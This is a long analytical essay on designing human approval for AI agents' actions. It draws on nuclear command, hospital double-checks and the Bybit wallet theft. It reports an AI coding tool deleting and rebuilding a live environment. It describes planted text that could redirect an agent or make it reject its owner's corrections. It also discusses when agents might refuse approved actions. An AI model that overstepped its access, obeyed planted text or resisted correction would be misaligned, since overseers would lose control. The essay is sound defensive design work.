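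Before signing, an approver can work out the worst result the permission allows and ask whether they could accept it. For the agent that pays bills, that result is a loss of $2,000 to one of 12 known suppliers. For the transactions that Drift's council members signed, it was the loss of everything on the exchange. Limits on the amount or number of uses do not help when a single use does all the damage, as with a transfer of administrative control. Governments face the same difficulty when they consider letting commanders use nuclear weapons after losing contact with their leaders. Such an action should wait for approval when it is about to be taken, unless waiting would be even worse.

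### Situations nobody foresaw

Limits restrict what the agent may do, but they cannot ensure that an action still makes sense. If one of the 12 suppliers went bankrupt during the outage, a $450 payment to it would meet every limit in the table, but the owner would have refused it.

Just Security gives a military example. A commander approves a drone attack on a particular formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. The directive allows this because it counts a particular formation as a "specific target group" that an operator can select. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may search the area for single tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation, because the approved group no longer exists and a tank nearby may never have been part of it.

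A smaller area or a shorter time limit would reduce the number of wrong tanks within reach, but it would not settle whether the original permission still applies. A condition could settle that, for example by requiring that at least eight tanks still be within 500 metres of one another, but this condition would not help if the next unexpected change were a column of refugees on the same road.

The safest general rule is that permission covers only the situations it describes, and the agent stops or moves to a safe state in any other. The agent can follow this rule only if it recognizes that a situation is new, which it may fail to do if its model of the world is wrong. The enforcement point can catch some of these cases with simple checks, such as whether a supplier's bank details have changed since the owner signed. For the rest, the limits at least keep the harm from a mistake to a level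 the owner accepted beforehand.

An agent that treats every small difference as a new situation will stop in most outages, but the owner can learn from those stops. If the agent halts three times in a month because a supplier changed the layout of its invoices, the owner can add that case to the next permission. The owner cannot learn about rare and dangerous situations this way, because each may happen only once.

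## What does a second approver add?

When a single use of a permission can do all the damage, the usual precaution is to require a second person's consent. Drift required this, but the thieves deceived two people. A second approver adds a lot of protection if the two would fail for different reasons, but very little if the same thing would fool both.

### The arithmetic of several approvers

Under *k-of-n approval*, at least *k* of *n* named approvers must consent. Let *w* be the chance that an approver wrongly consents to a bad action, and *u* the chance that the agent can't reach an approver. If the approvers fail independently, the chance that a bad action gets enough consents is

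*W* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *w*ⁱ (1 − *w*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to pick *i* approvers out of *n*. The chance that too few approvers are reachable is

*U* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *u*ⁱ (1 − *u*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *n* − *k* + 1 to *n*

When two people must both consent, these become *w*² and 1 − (1 − *u*)². The table assumes *w* is 5% and *u* is 10%. For simplicity, its middle column assumes everyone answers.

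| Rule | Bad action approved | Too few approvers reachable |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 5% | 10% |
| Either of two | 9.75% | 1% |
| Both of two | 0.25% | 19% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Three of five | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Requiring two people to approve instead of one cuts wrong approvals twentyfold but nearly doubles the chance of getting no answer. Requiring any two of three people to approve produces fewer wrong approvals and fewer unanswered requests than a single approver. Letting either of two people approve suits actions such as an emergency stop, where delay is worse than a mistake.

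A two-of-three rule has a weakness the table doesn't show: the action can go ahead even if the third person reviewed the request and refused. Suppose each approver also wrongly refuses 5% of good actions. Allowing for people who can't be reached, a system that counts only approvals lets through 0.6% of bad actions and blocks 5.7% of good ones. If a single refusal also stops the action, those figures become 0.07% and 15.6%. For a transfer of control, the extra blocked requests are probably worth accepting, since people can discuss a refusal and ask again.

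### When approvers err together

These figures assume that approvers make mistakes independently. A *common-cause failure* is one fault, deception or attack that defeats several approvers together. For example, two people may read the same false description, share the same wrong belief about a database, or trust the same colleague.

Reliability engineers often model this by assuming that a share β of each approver's errors is common to both. The chance that both wrongly consent is then approximately

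β*w* + ((1 − β)*w*)²

If a fifth of errors are shared, the chance that both approvers err is 1% + 0.16%, or 1.16%, nearly five times the 0.25% that independence predicts. Adding approvers does not reduce the 1% that comes from shared errors. A third required approver would lower the total only to 1.01%, while the chance that at least one approver is unreachable would rise from 19% to 27%. Reducing the shared fraction of errors from a fifth to a tenth would lower the total to 0.7% without adding anyone.

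Approvers can also err together without sharing anything, because some requests are harder to judge than others. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee worked this out for computer programs in 1985. If θ is the chance that an approver misjudges a particular bad request, and *w* is its average over all bad requests, then the average chance that two approvers both misjudge one is

*w*² + Var(θ)

where Var(θ) measures how much the difficulty varies. Suppose that nine bad requests in ten fool an approver 1% of the time and the tenth fools one 41% of the time. The average is still 5%, but both approvers consent 1.7% of the time, almost seven times the independent figure.

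A second approver also takes time and wrongly refuses some good actions. In the earlier example of when to ask, one approver caught 70% of bad actions, and asking was worth an average of 59 when a bad action did harm of 10,000. Suppose the delay from a second approver takes away another 5, and the second approver also wrongly refuses 5% of good actions. If the second approver catches 70% of the bad actions the first missed, the average rises to 70. If the second catches only 10% of those misses, the average falls to 52, and the company would do better with one approver. A second approver is worth asking only if they catch at least about a third of the first one's misses.

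### Two keys, one decision

Nuclear command is the most developed case of approval by several people. Its central problem is the conflict between readiness and restraint described earlier, which the political scientist Peter Feaver named the "always/never" dilemma. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) compares how nine nuclear-armed states handle it. A common method is the *two-person rule*, which requires at least two people to agree on a step. They may have to turn keys together or enter separate halves of a code. In some systems, one person gives the order and another verifies it, or missiles and warheads have separate chains of command.

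The rule divides the ability to launch, but in several countries one person still holds the authority to order it. Only the president can order a US nuclear strike. The president reads out a code that proves their identity, and a command centre turns the order into a message of about 150 characters. Launch crews compare codes in the message with codes from a locked safe. These checks establish only whether the order came from the president, not whether it was wise. A company can make the same mistake with an AI agent's payments if both approvers check that the request came from the right department without checking the bill.

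The United States combines two approval rules for its land-based missiles. Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* describes a squadron of 50 missiles with five crews of two officers. Both officers in a crew must turn their keys to cast one launch vote, and two votes are enough, so the missiles would still launch if all six officers in three crews refused. At the illustrative rates used above, a single crew would wrongly launch 0.25% of the time and be unavailable 19% of the time. Requiring two votes out of five lowers those figures to 0.006% and 0.6%. The two-person rule within each crew guards against a rogue officer, and the spare crews guard against absence, refusal or destruction.

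The crews' decisions are probably not independent either, because every crew receives the same message, and a forged order that passed the check would convince all ten officers. Lewis and Tertrais also cite a former launch officer who said that one crew can launch all 50 missiles in some circumstances. Measured rates are hard to find. US Strategic Command tests how reliably crews would receive and carry out a valid order, but according to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, it does not combine that figure with the reliability of the weapons. So the overall chance that an order would succeed is unknown.

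Requiring a second person to approve a nuclear launch order would guard against a president's bad judgment. The main objection is time, since a president who learns of incoming missiles may have less than ten minutes to decide. *Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) proposes that Congress require the president to consult the vice president, the defense secretary and the country's top military officer when time permits. None of them could veto the order. Lewis and Tertrais found no evidence that adversaries take a threat less seriously when a state decides collectively.

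Some informal resistance already exists. General Robert Kehler, who once led Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he would have questioned an order that came without a crisis, and officers must refuse an illegal one. But military discipline makes refusal unlikely, and Lewis and Tertrais expect officers to obey in the vast majority of cases. A check that the procedure requires is much stronger than one that depends on an officer breaking habit under pressure.

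### Locks that replace people

A *permissive action link* is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code. The two-person rule relies on the people beside the weapon, but the lock makes them depend on someone elsewhere. A gateway similarly makes an AI agent depend on someone elsewhere.

In *On Crimson Tide*, a letter published by the Naval Submarine League, Admiral Holland, a former naval planner, recalls that the locks began with American weapons on allied aircraft in Europe. The pilots needed a number from American custodians, who received it only after someone had authorized the weapons' use. By his account, the Air Force later chose locks for its Minuteman missiles to make up for cutting launch crews from four people to two.

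The US Navy resisted locks for decades, and American submarines got them only in 1997. A submarine launch needs the captain, three other officers and many of the crew, and the Navy argued that so many people would not join an unauthorized launch. A lock might also leave a submarine unable to fire if it lost contact with its commanders.

The Navy's argument depends on the crew's independence. A crew obeys one captain, hears the same announcements and has little contact with anyone outside, so a rogue captain might get most of them to go along. Rank and persuasion have no effect on a lock, but it works only if the people it is meant to restrain do not have the code.

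### Did the Minuteman code consist of zeros?

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, alleged in 2004 that the missiles' unlock code had been 00000000 until 1977. He said the Air Force worried more about delaying a legitimate launch than about preventing an unauthorized one. The military denied the allegation about the code, telling Congress that such a code "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

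Blair (2015) answered by citing Air Force manuals. Under the edition in force in June 1973, crews were to keep the eight code switches at zero "under normal conditions". The launch checklist had no step for entering a different code, so a crew member only had to turn a switch. In 1977 the Air Force installed new panels, and the March 1978 checklist required crews to enter a code that would arrive with the launch order. Blair also quoted an official history from 1977, which describes the change as removing the code from the launch centre to prevent an unauthorized launch.

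The phrase "under normal conditions" does not by itself prove that the switches stayed at zero during a launch. That claim depends on Blair's memory and the absence of any contrary instruction in the checklist. The official history is stronger evidence because it confirms that crews had previously held the code themselves, and the lock could not stop a crew that knew the code, whatever its digits were.

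Blair's account of the motive is less certain. He accused the Air Force of violating the spirit of President Kennedy's 1962 order to add safeguards. But the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed any decision on locks for these missiles until officials had considered a feasibility study. In the early years, the Air Force may not yet have been required to make the panel a real lock.

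The reason for the 1977 change also shows how a two-person rule can weaken. The rule required two qualified people to watch each other near the controls, but according to Blair, officers had long slept on duty and their superiors ignored it. The Air Force then wanted to save money by having fewer crews, each on duty more often, so it decided to let one officer nap. It installed the working lock to compensate for the sleeping officer.

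### When the president cannot be reached

Locks and second approvers protect the "never" side of the dilemma, but they could also make retaliation impossible if an enemy destroyed the capital. One remedy is *pre-delegation*, in which the president authorizes commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions.

President Eisenhower first gave such permission for air defence in 1956. In 1959 he approved instructions that let certain commanders respond to a major attack if they had no time or no way to reach the president. According to the National Security Archive, he watched the drafting closely so that nobody would read the instructions as a licence to use the weapons. Feaver and Geers report in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that up to seven senior commanders held launch authority at some point between his presidency and Gerald Ford's.

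Feaver and Geers explain why pre-delegation can't coexist with a lock that needs the president's code. The commander must already hold everything needed to issue a valid order when all contact has failed. The commander can therefore also issue an unauthorized order that looks valid to everyone below. Two officers at each later step would check it and find it genuine, so the whole system would depend on the commander's honesty and judgment.

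In January 1961 President Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy warned him that a commander who faced a substantial Russian military action and couldn't reach the president could start a nuclear war. Separate standing orders called for a full strike on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, regardless of which country had attacked. President Johnson's advisers persuaded him to revise those orders in 1968. Knight-Boyle writes that the government gradually ended pre-delegation, the practice of giving commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, and apparently withdrew the last formal authority in 1992. But Feaver and Geers wrote in 2017 that the public does not know whether any remains.

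The timing of such permission matters as well as its scope. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) classifies states by whether commanders gain the ability to use nuclear weapons in peacetime, early in a crisis or late in one. Withholding that ability until late in a crisis best prevents accidental and unauthorized use, but leaves the state less able to respond to a surprise attack.

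In Britain, only the prime minister can order a nuclear strike (The Japan Times, 2025). Two operators handle the order at every stage after it leaves the prime minister, according to *United Kingdom* (Gower, 2019), a former defence official's account. On the submarine, two officers other than the captain check it separately. But the weapons have no permissive action links, because the submarine may outlast its government and so must carry everything it needs to fire.

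Each new British prime minister writes a *letter of last resort* to the captain of every missile submarine. A captain may open it only after establishing that an attack has probably destroyed the government. According to Forces News, the prime minister can use the letter to order retaliation, forbid it, place the submarine under American or Australian command, or leave the choice to the captain. An enemy who doesn't know which option the prime minister chose can't count on escaping retaliation.

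Britain's letter of last resort gives a submarine captain advance permission that applies only after a long silence, but the silence may be due to a broken receiver. Britain therefore requires a series of checks over several days. The submarine is hard to find, so it loses little by waiting. An American land-based missile may not survive the first half hour of an attack, so days of checks would make it useless.

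### What hospitals learned from double-checking

Hospitals have tested second checks more directly than armies have. Many require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In a 1992 Australian trial, Kruse and colleagues found 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses when one nurse gave the medicine and 2.12 when two did, a reduction of 29%. If the second nurse had missed only 5% of errors, independently of the first, the reduction would have been 95%.

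Later evidence is mixed. Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in 2020 and judged three to be of good quality. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses double-checked as required. No study had measured harm to patients. In a small randomized trial with simulated patients, Douglass and colleagues found that pairs of nurses caught a wrong vial 100% of the time, compared with 54% for single nurses. Catching a wrong dose required a calculation, and pairs did so 33% of the time, compared with 9% for single nurses.

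Routine checks may achieve so little because the second person rarely checks independently. In the most informative study, Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of them, but only 36 of those (1%) received an independent one. In 93% of cases the first nurse told the second what to expect, for example by reading out the dose. Double-checking had no detectable effect on errors where the rules required it.

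When nurses chose to double-check without having to, the odds of an error were 29% lower. They may have picked cases where a second look was useful, or the nurses who chose to check may have been more careful anyway. Independent checks were too rare for the study to establish how well they would work, but it does show that people can follow a two-signature rule while almost never checking independently.

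### Why people relax

People often make less effort when they share a task, which psychologists call *social loafing*. In a 1979 experiment, Latané, Williams and Harkins asked people to shout as loudly as they could while wearing blindfolds and headphones. When people believed that one other person was shouting with them, they produced 82% as much sound as they did alone. When they believed that five others were, they produced 74%. The effect disappeared in later experiments when people believed that someone could measure their individual output.

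In 2000, Skitka and colleagues had people fly a simulated aircraft with an automated aid that sometimes failed to report a problem or gave wrong advice. Crews of two were as likely as people working alone to miss the problem or follow the wrong advice. Both crew members could rely on the same aid, which made it a common cause of failure.

If two independent approvers each became careless enough to approve 22% of bad actions instead of 5%, both would approve the same bad action only about 5% of the time, so the pair would still do as well as one careful person. This margin shrinks quickly when the approvers make the same mistakes. A system can reduce shared errors by hiding each approver's answer until both have decided, and by recording how many planted bad requests each person catches.

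An organization can give the two approvers different checks. For a payment to a new bank account, one could call the supplier on a number already on file while the other compares the invoice with the delivery record. A forged invoice might deceive both approvers if they only read it, but the supplier could tell the caller that the account is not theirs.

### Programs that failed on the same inputs

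People who work separately can still make the same mistakes. Engineers once hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a vote among the outputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that the versions would fail independently. Students at two universities used the same specification, without cooperating, to write 27 versions of a program that determined whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

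Each version had to pass 200 tests before the experiment began. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more inputs, and every version gave the right answer more than 99% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent, and eight versions failed together on two of those inputs.

Some programmers had made the same logical mistake. Others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same unusual inputs, such as points in a straight line. Eckhardt and Lee's formula describes the second pattern, and separating the teams more strictly would not have prevented it.

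Despite this result, a majority vote among several versions can still be more reliable than a single version. But multiplying the versions' error rates together does not give a trustworthy estimate of how often they will fail together. The same caution applies to two human approvers who have the same training and use the same screen.

### Two-person rules for AI

The European Union's AI Act has a two-person rule for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical traits. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in those fields could lead to arrest or deportation, so the exception could remove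 much of the protection.

The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027. Under the Act's introductory text, the person operating the system can be one of the two, and automatic logs of their checks may suffice. Article 14(5) does not explicitly require the second person to decide before seeing the first person's answer.

Two people are also likely to make the same mistakes when matching faces. A system that searches millions of photographs returns the most similar face it can find, so a false match will often be a lookalike. In a 2014 study by White and colleagues, passport officers accepted 14% of photographs that showed someone other than the person in front of them. If two officers' errors were independent, both would accept about 2% of such photographs, but they would do worse on faces that a computer had selected for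 their similarity. Checking where the person was at the time would add more than another look at the photographs.

Amazon added a second approver after an outage involving an AI coding tool, Kiro. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) had let Kiro change a live system the previous December. Kiro deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working on, and a service that customers use to track their costs was interrupted for 13 hours in one region of China. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, not the AI. It said Kiro normally asks before acting, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon denied the newspaper's report of a second such outage at AWS.

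Amazon then introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. A colleague might well notice that an engineer's permissions are too broad, the fault Amazon identified. But if the colleague reviews only the access and doesn't see the particular command, the tool can still take a destructive action that neither person considered.

### Two models from one family

Two copies of an AI model with the same instructions and the same request will mostly give the same answer, and text that tricks one will probably trick the other. Changing the wording or adding some randomness will make them disagree more often, but won't remove blind spots that both acquired in training. AI approvers are still cheap for companies to add, and they can work at any hour.

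A second model from a different company may still make the same mistakes as the first, so it adds less protection than a fully independent check would. In a 2025 study of more than 350 language models, Kim and colleagues found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design had more similar errors, but the most accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues reported the same year that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as their abilities improved. They also found that a model acting as a judge gives higher scores to models that resemble it, which is a reason not to have an agent's actions approved by a similar model.

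Both studies used models that are now old, and mostly tested them on questions with known answers instead of approval requests. The experiments by Kodathala and colleagues are closer to reviewing approval requests. When the agent's description left out an e-mail recipient, all 15 models missed it. No voting rule could have helped, because none of the models had that information.

A company can measure how much a second model adds by giving both models the same 1,000 bad requests. If each wrongly approves 50 and their errors are independent, they should share two or three mistakes. If they share 40, the second model catches only a fifth of what the first misses, which is too little to justify its cost in the example above. The company should use difficult requests, including attacks written to deceive these particular models, because easy ones will make the two look more independent than they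 are.

A person is not necessarily an independent check on a model either, since Anthropic's testers let through nearly all the dangerous commands that the classifier had missed. A simple fixed rule may be a better second check. A program that compares a payee's account number with a list the agent can't edit will miss many frauds that a model would catch, but planted text can't make it accept a number that isn't on the list.

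## What if the approver is compromised?

An attacker can look for whatever several approvers share, such as a web page, a login service or a manager. The best defence depends on what the attacker controls.

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can do | What helps | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stolen key or account | Approve without the person | Keys kept in hardware, fast replacement | A clearer display |
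| The approver's display | Get an honest person to approve a hidden action | A second display from another source | Hardware keys |
| A deceived, threatened, bribed or exhausted approver | Get a real person to approve | A delay in which others can cancel | A stronger login |
| A hostile insider's access | Pick the moment and avoid known checks | Separate roles, limits the insider can't change | Staff training |
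| The authorization service | Answer for every agent at once | Limits enforced elsewhere | More approvers on the same service |

An attacker can use an approver's account even if logging in requires several proofs of identity. After a login, the service gives the browser a *session token*, a temporary key that keeps the user logged in, and an attacker who copies it can use the account without logging in. The service should therefore require a new signature from the approver's device for each consequential approval, because an attacker can't produce one with the token alone.

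The people in the third row need different safeguards. Better information protects someone the attacker is deceiving, and a limit on requests protects someone worn down by them. Neither helps a person under threat. Some burglar alarms accept a *duress code*, which seems to work normally but silently calls for help, and an approval service could offer one. A bribed approver wouldn't use it, so somebody else must be able to stop the action.

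A hostile insider knows which checks nobody reads and when colleagues are away. A company can limit the damage by barring whoever appoints approvers from also approving payments or editing the gateway's code. A small company may not have enough people to separate these roles.

### The Bybit theft

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept a large reserve in a *cold wallet*, which it used only for occasional transfers. The wallet was a program on the Ethereum blockchain that released money once three of six authorized signers approved, according to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025). Signers prepared and reviewed transactions on a web page run by a supplier, Safe, and signed them with hardware wallets, small devices that store a key without exposing it.

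In early February 2025, attackers tricked a Safe developer and took over his workstation, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*. They copied session tokens for Safe's cloud account, which let them bypass its multi-factor login, as The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) reported. They then altered the web page's code.

Sygnia, a security firm that investigated the theft, found that the altered code activated only for Bybit's wallet and one other, which probably belonged to the attackers. The page worked normally for everyone else. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports that the code seems to have been in place for two days before the theft.

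On 21 February, Bybit's staff began a routine transfer out of the cold wallet, and the page displayed the correct details. According to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025), the page sent a different transaction to the hardware wallet when a signer approved. It then attached the resulting signature to the original details, so the next signer also saw a routine transfer.

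Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, signed last. He said that the web address was genuine, that all the signers had seen the expected details, and that he had not checked the transaction on his hardware wallet's screen (CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*).

The transaction replaced the program controlling the wallet with one the attackers had written. They emptied the wallet within 13 blocks, about two and a half minutes. Two minutes after the fraudulent transaction, they restored the clean code on Safe's page. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) puts the loss at about $1.5 billion. Published estimates of what investigators recovered or froze range from $40 million to a little over $100 million.

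On the day of the theft, Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) suggested that the attackers had broken into the signers' devices, as had happened in two smaller thefts the year before. Sygnia's interim report found no intrusion at Bybit. The attackers had stolen the money through a supplier's computer, which Bybit did not control.

### Why more signers would not have helped

The signature rule worked as designed, since three authorized people approved the transfer with their own keys. But they all relied on the same page to show them what they were signing, so one false display misled all three. If Bybit had required all six signatures, the page would have shown the same false transfer to three more people.

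An extra signer could have helped only by checking somewhere the other signers had not. The hardware wallet received the real transaction, which had a different destination and a field called "operation" changed from 0 to 1. That change allowed outside code to run with the powers of Bybit's wallet. Curvegrid notes that basic models of the device could not display such a transaction in readable form. Rivas and colleagues found the true and false versions easy to confuse even on better screens. The attackers had labelled their operation a "transfer", and Bybit had signed a legitimate transaction of the same type on 14 January.

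Suppose each signer had a 5% chance of spotting the change on the device, and any one of them could stop the transfer. Three signers would have caught it 14% of the time, and six signers 26%. Giving one required signer a trustworthy, readable display would have raised the odds of catching it far more.

In *k*-of-*n* approval, therefore, no more than *k* − 1 approvers should depend on any one display. Bybit required signatures from three of its six signers, so under this rule at most two could have used Safe's page, and the exchange would have needed three separate displays. An attacker who corrupted one display could then have obtained only two signatures.

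The displays must also run on separate machines. In the theft of about $50 million from Radiant Capital in October 2024, attackers controlled several developers' computers and falsified what Safe's page showed on them. They might also have been able to falsify a second supplier's page on the same computers.

### A second display and a hardware key

Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) describes the full procedure for checking a cryptocurrency transaction against a second display. The signer reads the details on one computer, compares the transaction's digest with the one on the hardware wallet, and repeats the check on another computer. This takes several minutes, and few people do it.

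If each of these checks takes five minutes, three signers who each approve ten large transfers a week would spend two and a half hours a week in total, which is little time to protect a billion dollars. At the same rate, a person who approves 200 actions a day for an AI agent would need almost 17 hours a day.

The proposed standard EIP-7730 would reduce this work. An application's developer publishes a file that translates its transactions, so the hardware wallet can display "Swap 0.5 ETH for minimum 800 USDC" instead of strings of digits. A corrupted laptop can't alter this display, but an error in the translation file would mislead everyone who relies on it. Ledger, a maker of hardware wallets, reviews the files before its devices use them.

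Bybit's hardware wallets prevented the keys from being copied, but the attackers didn't need to copy them. With a hardware key, a thief also has to get a person to press a button for each signature. It has few drawbacks apart from the risk of losing the device.

### Delays and cancellation

A time lock, the compulsory wait that Drift lacked, gives others a chance to cancel an approved action before it runs. Bybit's change of control also took effect immediately, so nobody could object. A wait is useful only if someone notices the problem before it ends. If noticing takes *m* hours on average, with exponentially distributed times, and cancelling takes *r* hours, a lock of *D* hours stops the action with probability

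1 − e^(−(*D* − *r*)/*m*), if *D* is greater than *r*

The table assumes that noticing takes 12 hours on average and cancelling takes one.

| Length of the wait | Chance of stopping the action |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0% |
| 6 hours | 34% |
| 24 hours | 85% |
| 48 hours | 98% |

A delay of any length is useless if nobody is watching for malicious actions. The attackers put the two programs they needed on the public blockchain three days before the Bybit theft, but this did not alert the exchange in time. The alert about a pending action must also reach people by some route other than the approval page, because a corrupted page could describe a change of control as a routine transfer for the full 48-hour delay.

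The lock has to depend on what an action does, because a lock on operations labelled "upgrade" would not have applied to Bybit's fraudulent transaction, which was labelled "transfer". A delay also makes coercion harder, since a kidnapper has to control the approver and keep everyone else from noticing until the delay ends.

Delaying changes slows legitimate work, including repairs. If an approver's key leaks, a company can't wait 48 hours to remove it. Changes that reduce someone's powers should therefore take effect at once, while changes that add powers, such as appointing a new approver, should wait the full 48 hours.

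Any one of several people should be able to cancel an action during the wait. If five people each have an independent 40% chance of noticing a bad action, at least one will notice 92% of the time. The right to cancel is fairly safe to hand out because someone who steals it can't approve anything, but they can block everything, including their own removal. One solution is to let a large majority of approvers remove a canceller after a longer wait that no single person can interrupt.

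### Limits no approver can lift

Designers can leave some actions out of the system. Rivas and colleagues argue that Bybit's wallet could do far more than the exchange needed. A simpler wallet that could only transfer money would have had no operation for replacing its controlling program, so no signature could have approved a replacement.

Such a wallet could still send everything to a thief's address if its signers were deceived. A fixed list of destinations would prevent this. If the list had contained only Bybit's own accounts, the attackers would also have had to break into one of them.

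A permanent limit also blocks changes the owner later needs. If the simple wallet turned out to have a flaw, Bybit could not repair it and would have to move everything to a new one. A limit on destinations can instead be changeable after a long wait, but then approvers can lift it, and it depends on someone watching during the wait.

Rivas and colleagues also suggest an internal service that compares each transaction with fixed policies. The service would need to be able to block transactions. Bybit's wallet accepted valid signatures no matter who submitted them, and the attackers submitted the signed transaction themselves, so a service that only watched Bybit's usual channel could have missed it. The wallet would therefore have to require the service's signature too.

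Bybit already had an AI system that looked for suspicious withdrawals. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* explains that the deception happened before the transaction reached the blockchain, and that Bybit's system probably did not cover Safe's computers or web page.

### When one service answers for everyone

Safe's page served many customers, and the attackers chose to rob one. A service that handles approvals for thousands of AI agents would be an equally attractive target. If enforcement points trust the service's reports of approval, whoever takes control of the service can approve anything for any agent. An attacker would still have to deceive people one by one if enforcement points instead verified a signature from each approver's own device.

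The service's operator also has to protect the process that delivers new code to users. Days after the theft, the security researcher adnanthekhan examined Safe's public release process in *(Not So) Safe{Wallet}*. He concluded that one developer's stolen credentials could still be enough to alter a release, though he found no evidence that the thieves had used this route. He recommended separating development from release and requiring a second person to approve each release.

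Operators often send new code to a few users first and watch for trouble. This would probably have missed the Bybit attack, because the altered page worked properly for everyone else. The browser can do a stronger check by comparing each script with a digest of the approved version. Rivas and colleagues say this would have prevented the theft if the attackers could change the scripts but not the page that listed the digests.

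### Recovering from a breach

The owner's first task is to stop further approvals without destroying the evidence. The FBI (2024) advises companies that suspect a North Korean intrusion to disconnect the affected device from the internet but leave it switched on, because shutting it down may erase traces of the attack.

The owner then has to decide which keys to replace. On the evening of the theft, Safe said it had found no unauthorized access in its logs. That later proved wrong, so an early report of no intrusion is a poor reason to keep old keys. Safe eventually rebuilt all its infrastructure and replaced every credential, according to the Safe Ecosystem Foundation, and then restored service in stages. This is slow and expensive, but replacing only the keys known to be stolen works only if the owner knows everything the attackers took.

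Replacing approvers should include revoking the access of people who have left. Blockworks' *Bybit attack shows ‘fundamental’ need for institutional-grade security* recounts how thieves took about $600,000 from users of Ledger's devices after tricking a former employee whose access still worked.

Revoking old keys does not cancel approvals already signed with them. The owner has to cancel those too, for example by changing the configuration number that every approval must match, as Drift did by accident.

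An offline agent can't be notified of the breach, so its list of valid approvers needs an expiry time, as do its own permissions. Suppose its enforcement point accepts a list for 24 hours. A thief who reaches the machine over a local connection with a stolen key can then approve actions for at most a day. Without an expiry, the key works until the machine reconnects, which may take months. But with the 24-hour limit, a machine that has been offline for a day rejects all approvals, even from its rightful owner standing beside it.

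Once the link returns, the enforcement point should fetch the current list before it accepts any approval. Each list needs a version number so that an attacker can't supply an old one. It also needs a signature from keys that nobody uses for daily approvals.

Those signing keys may also have changed while the machine was out of contact. In The Update Framework, an open specification for distributing software updates, the holders of the old keys sign each new set, and a machine that reconnects checks every set in order. If thieves hold enough of the old keys, they can sign a false new set, and someone then has to visit the machine.

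### Should the agent be able to refuse?

An approver who can only permit what the agent proposes has less power than one who can also give commands. If a thief steals the approval key for an agent that pays bills, the thief still needs the agent to propose a harmful payment, unless the key also lets its holder order payments.

Designers can remove this protection by accident. Suppose the approval page has a comment box and the agent treats comments as instructions. The thief can refuse a payment, type in a different account number and approve the agent's next proposal. To prevent this, the channel should carry only fixed answers, such as approve, refuse and stop, or the agent should treat comments as untrusted. Either way, the owner loses a convenient way to correct the agent's work.

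A stronger protection is to let the machine refuse an action that has a valid approval, as Waymo's cars can. The main argument is that the machine may have better or newer information than a distant person.

A rail disaster in Spain shows how much can depend on one remote permission. In October 2026, the country's transport minister said that a controller had let a train continue past a red signal after a safety system failed. The train collided with another, killing at least 68 people (Rzeczpospolita's *Katastrofa kolejowa w Hiszpanii. Minister ujawnił, dlaczego doszło do zderzenia* (2026)). A train that could not pass any red signal would have stayed where it was. But signals sometimes fail, and if no train could pass a faulty one, a single fault would close the line. Many railways therefore let a train pass a faulty signal, but only slowly enough to stop within the distance the driver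 can see.

The argument against letting an agent refuse instructions is that the agent itself may have gone wrong. Text planted in an e-mail could convince an AI agent that its real owner is an impostor. An agent that misunderstands what people want could reject instructions meant to correct it, which is the danger Carey raised about the off-switch game. An agent that has detected a thief looks the same to its owner as one that has stopped obeying. Refusal can also cause harm directly, as when an agent declines to close an account that is losing money.

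It matters who can override the machine's refusal to act. If the original approver can, a thief with that approver's key will override it. If nobody can, the overseers lose final control of the machine. Giving the override to a different person with a different key avoids both problems, but that person must be reached in time.

The case for refusal is strongest when a fixed rule outside the language model makes the decision, such as a daily payment limit. Engineers can test such a rule, and planted text can't override it. The agent should report each refusal and should not substitute another action of its own choosing. It should never be able to refuse an order to stop.

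Fixed rules miss dangers that nobody listed. A language model might detect that an approver who never works at night has just approved 40 transfers at 3 a.m. It could pause the transfers and alert a second person, who would decide whether they go ahead. Suppose 5 of 10,000 approved actions are fraudulent, and the model pauses four of those and 0.5% of the rest. The second person would review 54 actions. At ten minutes each, that is nine hours of work to stop four frauds, which is worthwhile for large transfers but not for small refunds.

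### Stop commands and the Polish railways

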